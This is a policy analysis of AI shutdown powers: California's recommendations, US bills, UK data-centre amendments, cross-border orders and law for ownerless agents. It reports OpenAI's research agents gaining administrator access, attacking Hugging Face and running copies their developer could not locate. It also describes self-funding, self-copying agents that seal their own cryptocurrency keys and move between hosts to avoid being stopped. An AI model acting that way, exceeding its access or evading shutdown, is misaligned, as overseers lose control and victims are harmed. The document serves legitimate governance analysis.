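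The state's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further. The California Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. Newsweek describes the report's plan as several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch.

The first layers apply before anything has gone wrong. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Developers would also have to write plans for containing or shutting down their models and have those plans verified. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article that the Lost Coast Outpost reprinted, adds that developers of large systems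 would have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down in an emergency. The federal bill, by contrast, calls for an inspection only after an order. A shutdown rehearsal before July might have shown OpenAI that it did not know where all the copies of its research model were.

Developers would also have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days under current state law. The 24-hour limit for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk would stay the same. If the 48-hour limit had covered the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 29 June, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. As with the federal deadline, this assumes that staff had understood the alert.

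The state could order a shutdown as a last resort, when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system itself. This would let a cooperative company fix the problem with its own engineers, who know the system best. The power would have been of little use in July, when OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing rather than refusing to stop them. A law would also have to define how long officials must wait before treating delay as refusal, since an agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

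These are still only recommendations. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Congress could override some state requirements. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That would threaten California's rules in those areas more directly than its shutdown order. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws, but the new text had not appeared by late November. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a draft in September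 that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law.

### Company, official or court

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have an emergency switch but let the developer decide when to use it, according to *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026). In September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and one objection is enough to block such a request. Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before anyone understands the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

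Kennedy's design avoids political misuse by giving the government no say. It would guarantee that a shutdown switch exists, which is useful if a company wants to stop its system but otherwise couldn't. But a company that would lose money every hour its system was off has a reason to wait for more evidence before using the switch. In July, OpenAI could have ended its tests but left them running.

Three other House members, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough.

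Anthropic favours having a judge decide whether a developer must shut a system down. Its draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to first show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred |
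| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

Going to court first need not be slow, since federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day. Going to court would also force the government to produce its evidence, which it did not do in the June letter to Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making a repeat harder, because it had just lost its two best models as a result of that letter, but that does not make its argument wrong.

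The bigger difficulty is the standard of proof. Officials would have to show an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is a prediction, and the best evidence for it is usually on the developer's machines. If they cannot get that evidence quickly, they may fail to prove a risk that is real. The word "catastrophic" also excludes many incidents. California's SB 53 limits it to an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face attack would fall far short of that threshold.

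The Kill Switch Act's test is easier to apply, because officials can prove that something has happened more easily than that it is about to happen. However, they can't act until it has happened. A law could combine the two approaches by letting an official order a short halt on limited evidence, then requiring a judge to approve anything longer. The 14-day limit on temporary restraining orders already works roughly this way.

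### The cost of being wrong

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names an official and lists the available measures, but it defines an incident so broadly that it sets only a loose standard for when a shutdown is justified.

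A sensible shutdown will often look like a mistake afterwards. Suppose a one-day shutdown would cost users $50 million, and officials see a 1% chance that the system will otherwise do $10 billion of damage that day. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the cost of the shutdown. Yet in 99 out of 100 such cases, the system would have done no such damage if left running. A court that required the government to show that a disaster was more likely than not would refuse all 100 orders. But if officials could act on a 1% chance, they could justify almost any shutdown, because nobody can measure such a risk accurately enough to prove them wrong.

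That freedom is dangerous if the official has other motives. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and a federal judge has already found that officials illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Because the definition covers harmless acts of concealment, a hostile Secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large developer. The duty to act proportionately would give the company a good argument in court, but its customers might leave before it won.

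The public might never learn the reasons for an order. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is justified because a description of a flaw can help the next attacker. A short public statement of the incident and the measures ordered would reveal much less and would make a pretext harder to hide.

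The power to suspend individual users needs particular care. After an incident, the Secretary could order a developer to cut off an account that the Secretary considers likely to break the law or merely the developer's terms of service. The bill gives only the company a right to petition the Secretary or go to the appeals court. A journalist who lost an account this way would have to bring a separate constitutional claim or depend on the company to object.

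Lieu replies that the government already shuts systems down, and does it badly. He says the June export order proves the need for his bill, because officials had to use "a blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is his strongest argument, since without the bill the government would still have this power, under laws with fewer safeguards. But the bill would not repeal those laws, so a Secretary who could not meet its conditions could ask the Commerce Department to issue another export order.

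He also says a shutdown would be a last resort. The text requires a proportionate response and tells CISA to consider a graduated scheme, but it doesn't oblige the Secretary to try a milder measure first. Congress could add that obligation, except where delay would be dangerous.

Lieu compares the power to product recalls, and existing recall laws support several of the competing designs. The Food and Drug Administration must first give a company the chance to stop distributing dangerous food voluntarily, as California would. It can then order the company to stop at once and offer it a hearing within two days, and the Kill Switch Act would similarly put the order before the appeal. But when a toy or another household product poses an imminent hazard, the Consumer Product Safety Commission goes to a federal court, which is closer to Anthropic's draft.

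Lieu and his supporters argue that a shutdown switch would help innovation, just as good brakes let people drive faster. Customers may trust agents more if they know somebody can stop them, and a developer that runs its model on its own machines can usually add a switch at modest cost. Paul's worry is a stronger objection to the shutdown order than to the switch, because a business may hesitate to build on a model that an official could turn off overnight. Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. As Lieu describes it, the poll asked only about the capability, so it does not show how many voters would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to use it.

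Much of the harm from a mistaken shutdown order would fall on people who depend on the system. A clinic that used a model such as Fable 5 to sort urgent messages would receive notice under the Kill Switch Act only "to the extent practicable", and nobody would owe it compensation. Moving users to an earlier version would reduce the disruption, if that version did not have the same fault. Bureau of AI advises businesses to find out in advance what would stop working if their supplier's model became unavailable. A regulator could ask developers for the same information before an emergency, so that whoever gives the order knows which services it would interrupt.

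## Proposed powers over data centres, and hosts abroad

Ordering a developer to shut down an agent achieves nothing if the developer does not control it. Suppose an unknown person downloads an open-weight model, rents machines near London under a false name, and uses them to run an agent that breaks into several hospitals' computers. Nobody can find the deployer, but the host can still stop inference. The host also has an address, staff and an electricity supply, so a government can give its staff orders and, if necessary, enter the building.

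Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wants British ministers to have a power of this kind. He told the House of Commons on 16 June 2026 that Greater London was Europe's largest data centre market, and that the government could regulate the centres because they were in the country, according to the Hansard text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). He had proposed a new clause, NC12, for that bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives.

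### What NC12 would allow

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it uses or deploys. The powers would exist only if ministers chose to make those regulations.

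The Secretary of State could use the powers only in an "AI security or operational emergency", and would need reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions were met. First, the security or operation of a relevant computer system, roughly one that an essential service relies on, must be compromised. Second, an AI system used or deployed by a data centre must have caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously. Third, the compromise must pose a catastrophic risk.

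NC12 defines a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of these outcomes:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant damage to Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The definition contains no figures for deaths or costs. "Reasonable likelihood" probably means less than "more likely than not", so the minister would not have to wait for patients to die before acting on the hospital attack. But a compromise must already have happened, so a worrying laboratory test would not be enough. The theft of a charity's donor list would fall well short of the definition, and on the published facts the attack on Hugging Face would too.

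The wording may also exclude the hospital intruder. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. The intruder has not made his agent available to anyone. The government could argue that the underlying model is available to anyone who downloads it, even though the copy attacking the hospitals is not. If a court rejected that argument, the clause would not cover the case in which an order to the host is most useful.

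Regulations under NC12 would have to require operators of data centres that train or run AI to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The AI Kill Switch Act proposed in the United States would not require such exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would also publish guidance for planning and licensing authorities, so a council might ask about shutdown equipment before approving a new data centre.

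An operator that failed to meet the requirements about equipment, communications, exercises or reopening would commit an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to, officials could close the premises or turn systems off themselves. The clause does not expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown direction, though the regulations could probably fix this.

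Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to send Parliament a report explaining why and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. This would make it harder for the minister to act on undisclosed evidence, as the American government did in its June letter to Anthropic.

An operator could ask the High Court to confirm, change or cancel what officials had done, and the court could order compensation. But read literally, the clause gives this right only when officials use their enforcement powers against a suspected offence. An operator that obeyed a direction immediately would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a government decision, in which English courts rarely award damages. The clause would therefore give a cooperative operator a weaker remedy than a suspected offender, presumably unintentionally.

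### The government's refusal and the Lords version

The government declined to adopt the clause, saying that ministers could instead direct regulated bodies to stop using particular tools. The bill already provides for directions in the interests of national security. Such directions would be the better remedy in some emergencies. If a scheduling agent used by hospitals began to corrupt patient records, a minister could tell the hospitals to stop using it, and the data centre's other services would keep running.

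But the hospitals aren't using the agent that is attacking them, so telling them to stop would achieve nothing. A minister could direct them to disconnect some of their own systems. That might limit the damage, but it would also disrupt care, and the agent could move on to other victims. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, quotes Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, calling the shutdown power a "vital safety net". The power would be for emergencies that directions to users cannot resolve.

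Clement-Jones tabled his own version in the House of Lords, with support from Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments up to 26 August. His version extends the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both.

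His version comes closer to covering the hospital intruder, because an emergency can involve any AI system operating from a data centre, even one that its deployer does not offer to anyone. But the minister could order the shutdown only of a data centre or of an AI system deployed on a substantial scale, and the intruder's agent is neither. The minister could close the whole data centre but could not order the host to stop one customer's agent, unless a court decided that the power to close a data centre included the power to close part of it. The new version's High Court provisions also refer to the wrong subsections because of numbering errors.

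In a separate clause, Clement-Jones proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for the most capable systems and inspect those systems. The institute could require a company to suspend a system that did not meet the standards. A suspension would affect the model's users without closing a building, and the regulations would have to provide for notice and appeals. This power would be little use against the hospital intruder, who runs his own copy of the model and would ignore the institute.

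*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules will follow after consultation with industry.

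*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, gives a broader account. Ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refused. The law could treat a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. The government therefore sought more influence over developers, while the last-resort clause focused on the places where models run. Smith complained that the amendment came so late that 26 October was likely to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it.

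The bill had been in development for more than five years, and a major vote on it was due on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

### Other customers in the building

The strongest objection to closing a data centre is the harm to everyone else who depends on it. In the June debate, an MP recalled a minister's explanation in January that the bill's essential services were those whose failure "poses imminent threat to life to the British public". The bill regulates data centres because so much depends on them, and closing one would deliberately cause the kind of failure the bill is meant to prevent.

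Accidental outages give some idea of the harm a shutdown could cause. During the heatwave of July 2022, the data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, overheated and failed. Staff lost access to electronic records and had to work on paper, and restoring everything took weeks. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud facilities in Virginia stopped some British customers from reaching their bank accounts and affected the tax authority's website. A planned shutdown could give customers a little warning, but an attack in progress might not leave time for it.

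A minister who closed a data centre might not know who would lose service. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, told MPs that she had been asking for seven years how far the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody tracked this across departments. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, said that about 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their systems in the cloud. The closure might therefore cut off some of the officials handling the emergency.

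Kidron proposed an amendment that could help fill this gap. It would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data centre of any size under the bill if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have to consider the centre's customers and its links to essential services. Officials could use the same information to decide which data centres they could close safely.

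An order aimed at one account avoids most of this harm. If a cloud company suspends the hospital intruder's account, its other customers notice nothing. A mistake also does less harm, because it cuts off only one innocent customer, who can complain and be reconnected. But someone must first work out which account the agent is using. That account may belong to another victim, as in July, although suspending it would at least block the agent's route.

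The order must also go to the right company. In many data centres the operator provides only the building, power and cooling, and customers bring their own machines. The operator can cut the power to a row of machines but usually can't see what is running on them. A cloud company that rents part of the building can suspend a single account, so it is often best able to stop the agent without affecting anyone else. But it might fall outside both versions, because the Commons version puts duties only on data centre operators and the Lords version adds only companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale.

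Closing a whole building makes more sense if the agent has gained administrator access to the host's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The agent might then be able to restore an account after the host suspended it. Even then, the host could first disconnect the affected machines from the network. Cutting the power would come later and might not work, because many cloud services automatically restart their customers' programs in another building when one fails. The agent could be moved along with the hospital records. To prevent this, the host would have to block the agent's account everywhere before turning anything off.

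The disruption from a closure also depends on the type of data centre. Sobel distinguished ordinary data centres from those designed for AI. Closing an AI data centre would probably interrupt access to fewer bank accounts and patient records, but it would cut off everyone using the models that ran there, possibly including hospitals.

Neither version of the clause requires the minister to try a narrower order first, despite the name "last-resort powers". Parliament could require the minister to explain in the seven-day report why suspending an account or disconnecting some machines would not have been enough. A minister who expected to defend that explanation in a debate would have a reason to check whether a narrower order would be enough before issuing a broader one.

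### Orders that cross a border

If the hospital intruder had rented machines in another country, a British minister could still issue an order. But under international law, British officials would need that country's consent to enforce it there, for example by entering the building or seizing the machines. Whether the host obeyed would depend largely on what it stood to lose in Britain.

A large cloud company with British staff, property and customers has a lot to lose, because Britain could fine it or restrict its business. Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, according to figures that Onwurah quoted from the competition regulator. But Britain might hesitate to punish a supplier that its own hospitals relied on.

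A company with nothing in Britain can often ignore the order. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information under Britain's online safety law. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Even if a company does business in both countries, a court at home may protect it. In 2017 Canada's supreme court upheld an order that Google remove certain websites from its search results worldwide. A few months later, a federal judge in California blocked the order's enforcement in the United States.

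The formal alternative is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its own powers. British prosecutors would send a request to the other country's central authority, where lawyers would check that it met local legal standards. Local prosecutors might then have to apply to a court before the police could approach the host. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama reported that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found in 2014 that requests normally took six to 24 months, far longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted less than five days.

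Mutual legal assistance is also designed mainly for gathering evidence of crimes. It suits the hospital case fairly well, because someone appears to have deliberately used the agent to attack the hospitals. It works less well for a break-in that no person intended, because the other country may refuse to help if it does not consider the break-in a crime.

The Budapest Convention has some faster tools. Each member must keep a contact point available around the clock, and can ask another member to have data preserved for at least 60 days. Preserving the host's logs helps investigators but leaves the agent running. The CLOUD Act agreement between Britain and the United States also speeds up access to records but provides no way to shut anything down.

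British investigators might also be unable to share what they knew with some countries. Telecompaper reports that the government's October proposals would limit information-sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Iain Duncan Smith, a Conservative MP, had warned in June that countries such as China could use shared information to pursue dissidents, and the limit is meant to reduce that risk. But if the intruder's host were in Brazil or India, British officials would need another legal route to send information gathered under the bill.

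Police forces can act together quickly if they have planned for it. In May 2024, Operation Endgame took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries within three days. The servers distributed malicious software, and the police had spent months identifying them. Each country acted on its own territory under its own law. Governments could prepare similarly for agents by agreeing whom to call, what evidence to send and which court could approve an urgent order.

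Without such a plan, the hospitals' quickest option may be to send the foreign host their logs and informally ask it to suspend the account for breaking its terms of service. A reputable host may do this within hours.

Foreign governments can also affect systems that Britain wants to keep running. Onwurah reminded MPs that the American government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kelly reports criticism that an AI kill switch solves only half of Britain's security problem while British companies rely so heavily on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that in June MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a national strategy on that reliance.

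### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which deals with AI risks more generally. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

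Shared alerts might have helped Hugging Face identify its intruder sooner, if OpenAI had recognised how serious its June security alert was. But sharing alerts would not require a host in one country to obey a shutdown order from another.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Governments have yet to negotiate the framework, which could include a duty to help stop a dangerous agent. A year would be very fast. The UN General Assembly agreed to begin work on a cybercrime treaty in December 2019 and adopted the text five years later, in December 2024. That treaty takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. A smaller group of countries could move faster by agreeing only to recognise one another's short-term emergency orders, with a local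 judge reviewing each order afterwards.

### Would agents move to permissive countries?

If some countries refuse to cooperate, deployers may choose to run their agents there. Most honest deployers would have little reason to, because they choose hosts mainly for price and reliability, and a power reserved for catastrophes is unlikely to affect them. Developers may respond differently to broader rules. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. This may disadvantage British users, but it is not evidence that anyone moved an agent abroad to avoid a shutdown.

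Criminals already look for hosts that ignore the authorities, and some companies, known as bulletproof hosts, sell this service. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one of them, the Russian company Zservers, for supporting a ransomware gang. Dutch police then took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. The Netherlands has excellent internet connections, which are useful to criminals, but it is much stricter with hosts than Russia is, so the police could reach the machines Zservers kept there.

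How easily an agent can move depends on where its model runs. An agent like Martin's can change countries in minutes, but the model's developer can still refuse to run the model for it wherever it goes. A large open-weight model needs many advanced chips, which fewer countries have and American export rules help to control. A small open-weight model can run on one ordinary computer, which no law about data centres would cover. As small models improve, more dangerous agents will be able to run that way.

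Moving abroad is a greater concern with the self-funding, self-copying agents that Dean Ball expects, because a copy could keep running in one uncooperative country with enough computers. Other governments could pressure that country by blocking traffic from its hosts, stopping payments to them or refusing to sell it chips. Each measure would also hurt lawful businesses there, and none would work well without the United States and China, which together control many of the networks, payment systems and chips involved.

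## Agents with no reachable owner

An ownerless agent is one that keeps running although its deployer is unknown, unreachable, dead or dissolved. A host can usually still stop it, but nobody will answer the host's questions, object to a mistaken shutdown or pay for the damage. Suppose Martin's fundraising agent, which copied the charity's donor list, is still running when he dies, and he has prepaid for two years of server hosting.

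### How an agent loses its owner

The agent still has a legal owner after Martin's death. His property passes to his estate, so his executor has the right to stop the agent, but may not know that it exists or have the password. The agent will probably stop anyway once Martin's bank closes his account, because the developer can no longer charge his card for the use of its model. It will carry on if he also paid for the model in advance, or if it runs an open-weight model on his server.

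Property that a company still owns when it dissolves also passes to a new owner. In England, that owner is the Crown, which can refuse to keep the property. A government office could therefore acquire an agent without knowing that it exists. A living owner can lose control of an agent by losing a password. A host can usually restore access for a customer who proves their identity, but nobody can replace a lost cryptocurrency key.

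Researchers have so far discussed these three routes for AI agents mainly as hypotheticals. Simpler software provides real precedents, such as PlugX, which kept contacting an address that its controllers had apparently abandoned.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can acquire and spend enough resources to keep itself running without a human sponsor. Such an agent could rent new machines as needed and treat each host as disposable. An agent with a balance of B dollars, daily costs of c and a smaller daily income of r lasts B/(c − r) days. If the agent costs $2 a day to run, the $500 in Zittrain's example would last 250 days with no income and 1,000 days if the agent earned $1.50 a day. The money would never run out if the agent earned $2 or more a day.

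The parts needed to run an agent with no reachable owner already exist. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points out that services such as Venice.ai sell inference on open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip. An agent can create its cryptocurrency key and seal it inside one, so nobody, including the deployer, can read the key or sign payments in the agent's place.

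Agents in Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, have their own wallets and social media accounts, sell digital tokens to cover their costs, and start successor agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a study of the project found that some agents survived in a real market while others died out, and that agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* overstates these agents' independence when it says that no human can reach in and stop them. A sealed key protects the agent's money, but the chip still needs electricity, and whoever owns the machine can switch it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that a wallet lets an agent pay for things without human approval, but operators can still shut down the model or the servers the agent relies on. Spore.fun is good evidence that agents can fund themselves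 for a time, but weak evidence that they could survive a determined attempt to stop them.

### Fagan on who owns a stray agent

An executor can inherit an agent only if somebody can trace it to the person who died. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers who should own an agent that nobody can trace to an owner. This can happen when an owner loses an agent that carries no identifying information, when an agent starts another one that carries no trace of its parent, or when somebody deliberately hides the connection, for example by collecting payments through an anonymous cryptocurrency address.

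Fagan, a law professor, worries particularly about tax. If an automated tax-filing service has no known owner, the government cannot easily tax its income, so the service can undercut competitors that pay tax. He wants every agent to have an owner whom the state can tax and victims can sue.

Two old rules of property law could supply an owner. Under accession, a new thing belongs to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected to. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the savings. Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to the first person who takes control of it, as when a hunter captures a wild elk.

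Fagan would use accession where the agent's origin is known. In his example, a company called Parent creates an agent to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the agent starts a business that sells medical software based on its discoveries. Fagan would give the business to Parent, because it depends entirely on what Parent built, and because companies would invest less in useful agents if they couldn't keep the proceeds. He says the law could also hold Parent strictly liable for any harm, so Parent would have to pay even if it had been careful. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions.

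If nobody can trace an agent running on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm, since it probably came from there. If such an agent is running on a large cloud service, he would generally let the first person who gained decrypted access to its code keep it, because the cloud company did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Hacking laws currently forbid outsiders from breaking in to claim an agent, so legislators would have to make an exception.

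Both rules work less well for agents that copy themselves. The case for accession weakens as copies rewrite their code and move between hosts, until nothing obvious connects the latest copy to the original deployer. First possession works for elk because only one hunter can bring home a particular animal, but ten people could each capture a copy of the same agent while an eleventh kept running, and none of the ten new owners could stop it.

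A new owner might not want to stop the agent anyway, since Fagan's rule encourages people to put agents to profitable use. Suppose an agent earns $50 a day by sending spam, costs $10 a day to run, and wastes $500 worth of other people's time. An owner who had to pay for the wasted time would stop the agent, but anyone who expected to pay would never claim it. It would appeal mainly to people who expected to escape liability, and they would keep it running for the $40 daily profit. Under first possession, good owners could therefore claim the harmless, profitable agents, while harmful ones remained unclaimed or went to people who expected to escape liability.

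For harmful agents that are hard to find, Fagan proposes that a government or charity pay a bounty to the first person to capture or eliminate the agent. He rejects automatic state ownership because declaring it would not give the state control of the agent and would discourage others from trying to capture it. But a host that has found an agent on its machines can stop it without owning it or decrypting its code. Ownership determines who receives the agent's earnings and who pays its debts, and the law can set separate rules for who may switch it off.

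### A legal power that depended on ownership

An American case about cryptocurrency shows what can go wrong when a power to act against software depends on someone owning it. Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, say, 100 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, receives a secret key, and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If thousands of people do this, an observer cannot easily match the deposits with the withdrawals. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and a North Korean group used the program to launder stolen money.

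The core of Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are software stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when a user prompts it. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove at least 20 of these contracts. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, relying mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

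Six users sued, and in November 2024 they won in a federal appeals court. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) held that property must be ownable, and that nobody could own software that no one could alter, remove or stop others from using. He rejected the lower court's comparison of the software to a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He recognised the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology outside the sanctions law but left it to Congress to amend the law. The sanctions had not stopped the software, which anyone with an internet connection could still use.

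According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the Treasury had not asked the full court to rehear the case by the end of 2024. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors could still pursue the people behind the program. In August 2025 a jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

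The ruling would not protect most AI agents. It interprets one sanctions law and binds federal courts in only three states. An agent's model also has to run on a machine that somebody can unplug, which makes it more like the vending machine. But an agent could keep its money in an unalterable smart contract that paid its hosting bills, and the Treasury might be unable to block that contract. Even an agent that counted as property could fall outside the sanctions law if it had no owner, because the law also requires a foreign interest in the property. A shutdown law could avoid both problems by applying to anyone who runs a dangerous agent on their machines, regardless of ownership.

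### Wrecks and compulsory insurance

Shipwreck law already lets a coastal country remove a wreck because it is a hazard, without first becoming its owner. The *Nairobi International Convention on the Removal of Wrecks* (2007) gives this permission up to 200 nautical miles from the country's coast. It took effect on 14 April 2015, according to CIL's treaty database entry, *2007 Nairobi International Convention on the Removal of Wrecks*. No treaty gives the same permission for derelict satellites.

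The registered owner has the first duty to remove a hazardous wreck, and the coastal country sets a deadline. If the owner misses the deadline or cannot be contacted, the country may remove the wreck by the most practical and fastest means consistent with safety and protecting the sea. In an emergency, it can act as soon as it has informed the owner and the country where the ship is registered. Its measures must be proportionate to the hazard and must end once the wreck is gone.

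Ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. The coastal country can claim its costs directly from the insurer, even if the shipowner is bankrupt. Transport Canada's *Overview of the Nairobi International Convention on the Removal of Wrecks, 2007* describes the convention as the first international agreement to provide for compulsory insurance, direct claims and strict liability for wrecks beyond territorial waters. Member countries must also ensure that large ships using their ports are insured, whatever flag they fly.

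A host could do the same job as a port by refusing to run a high-risk agent without proof of insurance. The convention also requires policies to stay in force for at least three months after notice of early cancellation. A similar rule for agents would give the host time to find the deployer or stop the agent before the cover ran out.

The convention is a good precedent for letting a state remove a dangerous thing that it does not own, and for arranging the funding in advance. It is less useful for agents that move or copy themselves, because a wreck's location determines which country may act, and a wreck does not multiply. The insurance covers the cost of finding, marking and removing the wreck, so an equivalent policy would pay for shutting down Martin's agent but would not compensate the charity. The insurer can also refuse to pay if the owner caused the wreck through wilful misconduct.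 If the same defence applied to agents, an insurer might pay nothing when somebody deliberately released a harmful one.

### Pythons and bounties

Florida has had to deal with a dangerous, ownerless animal that multiplies, the Burmese python. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first ones into the Everglades, where the snakes have since devastated native wildlife. Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* cites research that found raccoon and opossum numbers had fallen by 99%. Nobody knows who released the first snakes, so the state has nobody to sue. The article compares the pythons mainly with physical robots, such as a driverless taxi that keeps earning fares and buying electricity after its owner has gone.

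Florida requires permits to keep many wild animals, and in 2021 it put Burmese pythons on a list of high-risk reptiles. Since 2017 it has also paid selected hunters an hourly wage plus a bounty. They receive $50 for a python longer than four feet, more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest.

Stone and Stone concede that the pythons seem to be winning. The programme may have slowed the snakes' spread, but it is poor evidence that bounties can eliminate something that reproduces. It is better evidence for acting before release. They regret that owners did not have to tag and sterilise their snakes, and that nobody set up a fund for catching escaped ones. For robots, they propose tags and a licence fee based on how hard each machine would be to catch. The fee would go to whoever captured an abandoned robot, or back to the owner if they disposed of the robot properly.

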